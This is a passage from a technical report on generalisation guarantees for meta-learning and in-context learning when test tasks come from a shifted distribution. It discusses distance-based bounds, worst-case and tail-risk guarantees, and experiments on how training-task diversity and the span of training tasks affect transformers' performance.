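$$\frac{1}{m}\ln\frac{1}{Q(\theta^*)},$$

where Q(θ\*) is the density of the task distribution at the true task. A predictor needs more evidence to accept a task that it considers improbable. For a weight ten standard deviations from the centre, the logarithm is 50.9 under a Gaussian and 9.7 under a t-distribution with ν = 3 and the same variance, so the Gaussian predictor needs about five times as many examples. At two standard deviations the Gaussian is slightly better, with 2.9 against 3.7.

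To test this, they trained small GPT-2-style transformers on linear functions with eight weights, noisy outputs and 64 examples per prompt. They drew the functions' weights from t-distributions with ν of 3, 5 or 10 or from a Gaussian, all with the same variance. They tested every model on the same tasks, whose weights were Gaussian but centred away from zero. With unlimited training tasks, the Gaussian-trained model was best when this shift was small, and models trained on heavier tails were best when it was large. Widening the Gaussian did not produce the same robustness, which suggests that the tails matter rather than the overall spread.

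With few training tasks, the heavy-tailed models lost their advantage on shifted tasks. They matched and then overtook the other models only when trained on more tasks. This is the predicted trade-off, in which heavier tails help a model identify unusual tasks but make it harder to generalise from few training tasks.

The trade-off was weaker in a second setting, where each task was a random process that keeps returning to its long-run average. Heavy-tailed training improved results there under large shifts and did little harm without a shift. A third setting varied how strongly each item depended on the distant past. Cutting the number of training tasks from 5,000 to 500 tripled the error when this dependence was strong but barely changed the error when the dependence was weak, as expected from the term with B.

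These experiments support the direction of the effect that the theory predicts, but not its formula. They use squared error, which violates the theorem's condition on the loss, and they measure error on the test tasks instead of the gap that the theorem bounds. The comparison without shift also favours the Gaussian-trained model, because the test tasks come from its training distribution, while the other models are tested on tasks with lighter tails than those they trained on. Its lead on unshifted tasks is therefore not evidence that heavy tails worsen generalisation. Better evidence is that models trained on heavy-tailed tasks lose their lead on shifted tasks when there are few training tasks.

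## When test tasks come from a different distribution

Apart from the regret bounds, the guarantees so far assume that a new task comes from the task distribution Q. Now suppose the test tasks come from a distribution Q′ that may differ from Q. A learner may do well on every task from Q and badly on every task from Q′, so a guarantee must either limit the distance between the two distributions or restrict which tasks can occur.

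### The price of changing the distribution

For losses between 0 and 1, the simplest guarantee is

$$L_{Q'}(A)\le L_Q(A)+\mathrm{TV}(Q,Q'),$$

where TV is the total variation distance, here the largest difference between the probabilities that Q and Q′ give to the same set of tasks. To see why this holds, fix the learner and consider the proportion of tasks on which its expected loss exceeds some level. Replacing Q with Q′ changes that proportion by at most TV, whatever the level. The population loss is the average of these proportions over all levels from 0 to 1, so it also changes by at most TV.

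Suppose a learner gets 30% of queries wrong on tasks from Q, and one future task in ten comes from a source that Q never produces. Then TV is 0.1 and the new error rate is at most 40%. (A direct calculation gives 37%, because the other nine tenths of the tasks still average 30%.)

Under a fixed class-disjoint split, training and test tasks use different classes. The set of all tasks built from training classes therefore has probability 1 under the training distribution Q and 0 under the test distribution Q′, so the total variation distance between them is 1. The bound then only guarantees a loss of at most 1, which was already known. It therefore gives no useful guarantee for the image benchmarks on which most few-shot methods are compared.

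Total variation also does not reflect how similar two tasks are. When Garg and colleagues tripled the weights of their linear functions, the total variation distance between the old and new task distributions was about 0.999, but the transformer's error remained small.

### A distance that recognises similar tasks

Liu and colleagues compare two tasks using the Wasserstein distance, which measures how far the examples of one must move to match those of the other. To compare task distributions, they pair the tasks of Q with those of Q′ so that the average distance within pairs is as small as possible. They call this smallest average the *lifted* Wasserstein distance, 𝕎(Q, Q′).

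For example, suppose there are 1,000 training functions, all linear, and each test function has a weight vector 0.001 away from that of a training function. No test function is also a training function, so the total variation distance is 1. But if inputs have length at most 1, the lifted distance is at most 0.001.

The distance bounds the change in loss if small changes to the data have small effects. Let c_ℓ be an upper bound on how fast the loss changes with the label or the prediction, and c_f an upper bound on how fast the prediction changes with the query or the examples in the prompt. The proof has three steps.

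1. Pair a task from Q with one from Q′, and pair their examples. Moving from one task to the other shifts the query, its label and the examples in the prompt.
2. Add up the effects of these shifts. The expected losses on the two tasks differ by at most C times the distance between the tasks, where
$$C=c_\ell\big(c_f+\sqrt2\,\max\{1,c_f\}\big).$$
3. Average over the best pairing of tasks. For a fixed model, the population losses under Q and Q′ differ by at most C·𝕎(Q, Q′).

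For a model trained on tasks from Q and tested on tasks from Q′, the bound by Liu and colleagues on the loss in excess of the best model's keeps its earlier terms and gains one more,

$$2C\,\mathbb W(Q,Q').$$

The factor of 2 arises because the distance enters the proof twice, once for the trained model and once for the best model it is compared with.

Besides the two limits on sensitivity, the theorem assumes bounded inputs and outputs, training tasks drawn independently from Q, independent examples within each task, and training that finds the lowest training loss. It compares the model only with the best one available for Q′, which may do badly too.

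With c_ℓ and c_f both equal to 1, a distance of 0.001 adds about 0.005 to the bound. But for a deep network, the proof's value of c_f is very large because it multiplies a constant for every layer. If the attention step and the feed-forward step each have a sensitivity of 1, every layer contributes a factor of at least 4, so 12 layers give at least about 17 million. Keeping the extra term below 0.1 would then require a distance of about one billionth. A trained network may be far less sensitive than this, and the gradual form of the bound at least agrees with Li and colleagues' finding that loss rose steadily with a function's distance from the nearest training function.

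For photographs, researchers also have to choose how to measure the distance between two examples, because two pictures of the same dog against different backgrounds can be far apart when compared pixel by pixel.

### Mixing old tasks with a few new ones

Sometimes a developer already has a few tasks from the new distribution. *Transfer Meta-Learning* (Jose, Simeone and Durisi, 2020) gives the example of a health application trained on one population of users and deployed in another. In the paper's setting, a fixed share of the training tasks comes from Q and the rest from Q′, and the meta-learner minimises a weighted average of the losses on the two groups.

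A simple calculation shows when the old tasks are worth including. Take a learner fixed in advance, with T tasks from Q and T′ from Q′, and give the old tasks a weight of λ. With probability at least 1 − δ, its loss under Q′ exceeds the weighted average by at most

$$\lambda\,\mathrm{TV}(Q,Q')+\sqrt{\Big(\frac{\lambda^2}{T}+\frac{(1-\lambda)^2}{T'}\Big)\frac{\ln(1/\delta)}{2}}.$$

With 1,000 old tasks, 50 new ones and δ = 0.05, the new tasks alone give a margin of 0.17. If the total variation distance between the old and new task distributions is 0.1, the best weight for the old tasks is about 0.8 and the margin falls to 0.13. The old tasks tighten the guarantee only if this distance is smaller than the margin from the new tasks alone, so in this example any weight on them makes the guarantee worse once the distance is above 0.17.

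Jose and colleagues give bounds for learners chosen from the data, and they measure the shift differently. Their bound on the average gap uses the Kullback-Leibler divergence between the distributions of data that the two environments produce. Their high-probability bounds use the logarithm of the ratio between a task's probabilities under Q and Q′. If Q and Q′ share no tasks, that ratio is infinite or zero and the bounds give no guarantee.

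Comparing data instead of tasks can help here. Suppose the old patients had true resting pulses of exactly 60, 70 or 80, and the new ones have 65 or 75. The two groups have no task in common, but their noisy readings overlap, so the divergence between the readings is finite. Photographs of disjoint classes don't overlap in this way.

Jose and colleagues also turned one of their bounds into a training method. In their experiment, it could achieve lower loss on new tasks than minimising the weighted average when there were few tasks and few examples per task. With more of both, the two methods became the same.

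### When only the inputs change

Wakayama and Suzuki consider a shift in which the distribution of inputs changes but the functions and the noise do not, as might happen when a hospital buys a new scanner but the diseases stay the same. The best prediction for any given prompt does not change, because it depends only on how common each function is and how noisy the outputs are.

The Bayes gap is the trained model's average squared distance from that best prediction. They prove that it changes by at most a constant times the Wasserstein distance between the old and new prompt distributions, averaged over prompt lengths. The constant depends on the smoothness of the model and of the best predictor. The result requires bounded inputs and functions, but it holds for any model weights, however the model was trained.

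The posterior variance depends only on the test prompts, and no model can remove it. It can still change, because new inputs may give less information about the function. For example, if every input in a prompt is nearly the same, even the ideal predictor learns little.

The large error that Garg and colleagues found after tripling the inputs was entirely Bayes gap. Their prompts had 40 noise-free examples, enough to determine the function's 20 weights at any input scale, so the posterior variance was zero.

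### Which distances can be estimated?

| Distance | Value for tasks with disjoint classes | What samples can establish |
|---|---|---|
| Total variation between task distributions | 1 | a lower limit, but no upper limit without further assumptions |
| Likelihood ratio between task distributions | infinite or zero | an estimate, given a model of both distributions |
| Lifted Wasserstein | finite if inputs and labels are bounded | an estimate, but it improves slowly |
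| Wasserstein between inputs | does not apply, since the tasks must not change | an estimate from unlabelled inputs |

Training a classifier to tell old tasks from new ones gives a lower bound on the total variation (TV) distance between their distributions. If the classifier is right 80% of the time on fresh tasks, half of them old and half new, TV is at least 0.6. But a guarantee needs an upper bound, and this method can't give one, because a poor classifier may fail even when the distributions differ.

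The lifted distance is easier to estimate, because a large enough sample of tasks comes close to the distribution it was drawn from. In the rates given by Liu and colleagues, the error from having only T tasks falls as T^(−1/s), where s measures the complexity of the task distribution. With s = 10, halving this error takes about 1,000 times as many tasks. The error from having only m examples of each task falls as m^(−1/(d+1)), where d is the number of inputs. With 20 inputs, halving it takes about two million times as many examples, but if the examples lie on a five-dimensional surface, 32 times as many are enough.

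When only the inputs change, unlabelled test inputs are enough if we know how smooth the functions are, because smoothness limits how much the output can change when the input does. Jose and colleagues also point to distances tailored to a particular loss and class of models, which earlier work on transfer learning estimated from finite samples of both sources.

Anyone with plenty of labelled tasks from Q′ doesn't need these distances, because Hoeffding's inequality applies to a fixed learner's scores on those tasks no matter how far Q′ is from Q.

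### Guarantees without a known test distribution

A developer may have no sample of the future tasks, but can still ask how well any learner could do in the worst case. Lucas, Ren and colleagues (2020) do this in *Theoretical bounds on estimation error for meta-learning* without assuming a distribution over tasks. In their setup, an opponent picks the training tasks and the new task from a given family, and the learner must estimate the new task's parameters from k examples of it.

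Their lower bounds use a set of J tasks from the family. Any two tasks in the set have clearly different parameters, yet their data look alike, so that one example gives at most u bits of information for telling them apart. If the T training tasks and the new task do not exhaust the set, the worst-case loss is at least

$$\psi\;\frac{\log_2(J-T)-ku-1}{\log_2 J},$$

where ψ is the loss from an error of half the minimum distance between two tasks' parameters. The number of examples per training task does not appear in the formula. In this construction, even perfect knowledge of a training task helps only by ruling it out as the new one.

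With 1,024 tasks, five examples of the new task and half a bit of information per example, the bound is 0.65ψ for 24 training tasks, still 0.55ψ for 512, and 0.11ψ for 1,000. A second bound, unlike the first, depends on the amount of training data. In it, one example of the new task has the same effect as 1,023 examples of training tasks.

These bounds apply to every learner, including one that knows the full list of 1,024 tasks. They are deliberately pessimistic, perhaps too much so, as Lucas and colleagues acknowledge, because they assume only a weak relation between tasks. Data from earlier patients greatly improve the estimate of a new patient's pulse when true pulses vary little, but a worst-case analysis over all possible pulses does not reflect this benefit. Lucas and colleagues add such structure by studying linear functions whose weights cluster around a common centre. They find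 that training tasks can then help a lot if the noise in the new task's examples is much larger than the variation between tasks.

A less extreme response is to look at the average loss on the worst share a of the tasks from Q. Wang, Lv and colleagues train on this kind of objective when they average only over the tasks with the highest losses. The quantity also gives a guarantee under shift, because

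$$L_{\text{worst }a}(A)=\max\big\{L_{Q'}(A):\ Q'(S)\le Q(S)/a\ \text{ for every set of tasks }S\big\}.$$

It is the highest average loss under any distribution that makes no task more than 1/a times as common as it was originally. The worst such distribution puts all its weight on the hardest tasks, and because of this limit, it must spread that weight over the entire hardest fraction a of tasks.

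Suppose a learner makes no errors on 80% of tasks and has a loss of 0.5 on the rest. Its population loss is 0.1, and its average loss on the worst fifth of tasks is 0.5. Its average loss at test time cannot exceed 0.5 if no kind of task becomes more than five times as common, or 0.2 if none becomes more than twice as common.

This approach assumes that Q already produces every task that will matter, even if rarely. A task with probability zero under Q stays at zero, so the guarantee does not cover classes absent from training. Small shares are also hard to measure. For a fixed learner and losses between 0 and 1, a standard bound on the distribution of losses gives a margin of

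$$\frac1a\sqrt{\frac{\ln(1/\delta)}{2T}}.$$

With 600 tasks and δ = 0.05, the bound's margin of error is 0.25 for the worst fifth of tasks and 1.0 for the worst twentieth, which amounts to no guarantee. The bound also assumes that the loss on each sampled task is known exactly. With few queries per task, some tasks fall among the worst only because their queries happened to be hard, so the estimate is too high on average.

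### How wide a range of training tasks is needed?

None of these guarantees explains why some transformers learn functions far outside their training range. Researchers have tried to find out what the training tasks must contain to make this possible, starting with how many tasks there are. According to Goddard and colleagues, Raventós and colleagues (2023) found that the number of training tasks affects whether a transformer can learn new linear functions from the same distribution, and that functions with more inputs require more of them.

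Goddard and colleagues added a second variable, the range of tasks. They set it by changing the angle of the spherical cap that contains the training weight vectors. In their main experiments, each function had ten inputs and a weight vector of length 1, and each prompt had 50 examples. They trained 12 models with angles from 15 to 180 degrees (the whole sphere), then tested each model in 5-degree bands at increasing distances from the centre of the cap.

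The models handled every direction above a threshold of about 120 degrees. This threshold was the same for transformers with two, three and ten layers, and for functions with as few as three inputs. It rose to about 135 degrees with noisy outputs or yes-or-no labels. When the task was a small non-linear network, the threshold was about 60 or 135 degrees, depending on how the network's weights were sampled.

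With ten inputs, a 120-degree cap contains about 94% of all directions, so the models had trained on most of the space. With three inputs it contains only 75%, yet the threshold did not change, so Goddard and colleagues argue that high-dimensional geometry alone cannot explain the result.

The three regimes described at the start of the report come from 480 models, four for each combination of 12 angles and ten training function counts between 4 and 2,048. Goddard and colleagues counted a model as successful if its error was below 1% of the largest possible error. With a wider cap, models needed more training functions to succeed even inside it. To succeed on the opposite side of the sphere, they needed both many functions and a wide cap, and how wide it had to be depended on the number of functions.

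An ideal Bayesian predictor whose prior covers only the cap would not produce these successes, because it assigns zero probability to functions outside the cap. Yet transformers trained on caps of 45 degrees or more beat that predictor on the far side of the sphere. This is compatible with their training data, because once a prompt has ten noise-free examples, ordinary least squares recovers the function exactly, whether or not it lies in the cap. Knowing the cap helps only with shorter prompts, where the models trained on narrow caps did beat least squares. A small Bayes gap under Q therefore does not determine what a model does with prompts that Q never produces.

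### Combinations of training tasks

*The Effect of Training Task Diversity on In-Context Learning* (Kwon, Xu and colleagues, 2026) offers a theory of when in-context learning generalises to tasks from a different distribution. Suppose each function has three inputs, and every training function uses either the first input alone or the second alone. A function that uses both never occurs in training, but its weight vector is a combination of training weight vectors and so lies in their *span*. The weight vector of a function that uses the third input lies outside the span.

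For a transformer reduced to one layer of linear attention, Kwon and colleagues prove that the optimal trained model handles every function in the span. As training and test prompts grow longer, its error falls to the variance of the noise, σ². If the test functions instead lie in a subspace tilted out of the span by an angle θ, the error tends to

$$q\sin^2\theta+\sigma^2,$$

where q is the number of dimensions of the span. The model in effect recovers the part of the weight vector that lies in the span and sets the rest to zero. It therefore misses a share sin²θ of the signal, which is a quarter at 30 degrees and everything at 90.

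The positive half of this theorem is less surprising than it looks, because the one-layer model depends on Q only through the covariance matrix of the weights. That matrix can be the same whether each function uses one input or both, so the model cannot specialise in functions that use only one, whereas an ordinary transformer could. A six-layer GPT-2-style network provides better evidence because it behaved the same way, with error close to zero throughout the span and persistent error outside it.

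Kwon and colleagues infer that in-context learners only appear to generalise outside their training distribution, and that they succeed only when test tasks lie within the span of the training tasks. There is good evidence that this condition is necessary for linear functions. Goddard and colleagues cite a 2025 experiment by Hill, Eyre and Creager in which transformers failed on weight vectors orthogonal to those used in training.

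Meeting the span condition is not enough, however. Even a 15-degree cap contains ten independent directions, so it spans the whole space. The models of Goddard and colleagues still failed outside narrow caps, probably because the tasks in such caps vary very little in most directions. For the 15-degree cap with ten inputs, the average squared weight is about 0.94 along the central direction and about 0.006 in each of the other nine. A model can therefore achieve low training loss while treating those nine weights as small. The training tasks have to vary substantially in every direction that the test tasks use.

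In these results, diverse training does take a model beyond its training distribution in one sense. The functions that use both inputs have probability zero in training, and the total variation between the training and test distributions is 1. But no experiment described here shows diverse training leading to success on functions with a component that the training functions lacked. For tasks such as translation or image recognition, there is no agreed way to compute a span, so the condition cannot yet be checked in advance.

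### Diversity or similarity to the test tasks?

More diverse training can make results worse. Myren, Parikh and Klein (2026), in *Meta-Learning to Address Data Shift in Time Series Classification*, built 243 tasks in which a model must decide whether a five-second seismic recording contains an event. They varied five simulator settings, each with three levels, and added real background noise to the simulated signals. Each task has 420 recordings, half of them with a signal.

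They trained a separate model on each task and measured the similarity of two tasks by how closely their models' internal representations matched. This measure had some predictive value, since models transferred better between tasks with higher similarity scores. They then grouped the tasks into a tree by similarity and reserved one large branch of 102 tasks for testing, deliberately making the test distribution different from the training distribution. A second test used 35 tasks made from real earthquake recordings.

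The experiment compared two ways of sampling the remaining tasks during training. Uniform sampling gave every task the same probability. Diverse sampling gave each branch of the tree equal weight, so the model saw fewer near-duplicates. Diverse sampling lowered accuracy on the simulated test tasks, where it had shifted training towards tasks less similar to the test tasks, and raised accuracy on the real earthquakes, where it had shifted training towards more similar ones.

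This is good evidence that diversity does not always help. It is weaker evidence that similarity is what matters, because the study used only two sampling schemes and two test sets. Myren and colleagues also kept the number of training tasks fixed and used only two meta-learning methods, both relatives of MAML. They found that models adapted more slowly to the real earthquakes than the similarity score suggested, so the score misses part of the shift.

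The result is consistent with the results for linear functions. Widening a cap adds training functions closer to the far side of the sphere, so it increases both diversity and similarity to the test tasks. Rebalancing a fixed set of seismic tasks can increase diversity while reducing that similarity. The distinction between diversity and similarity may also explain why adding seven datasets to ImageNet in Meta-Dataset greatly improved accuracy on new sketches and characters but slightly lowered it on traffic signs, which did not closely resemble any of the added datasets.
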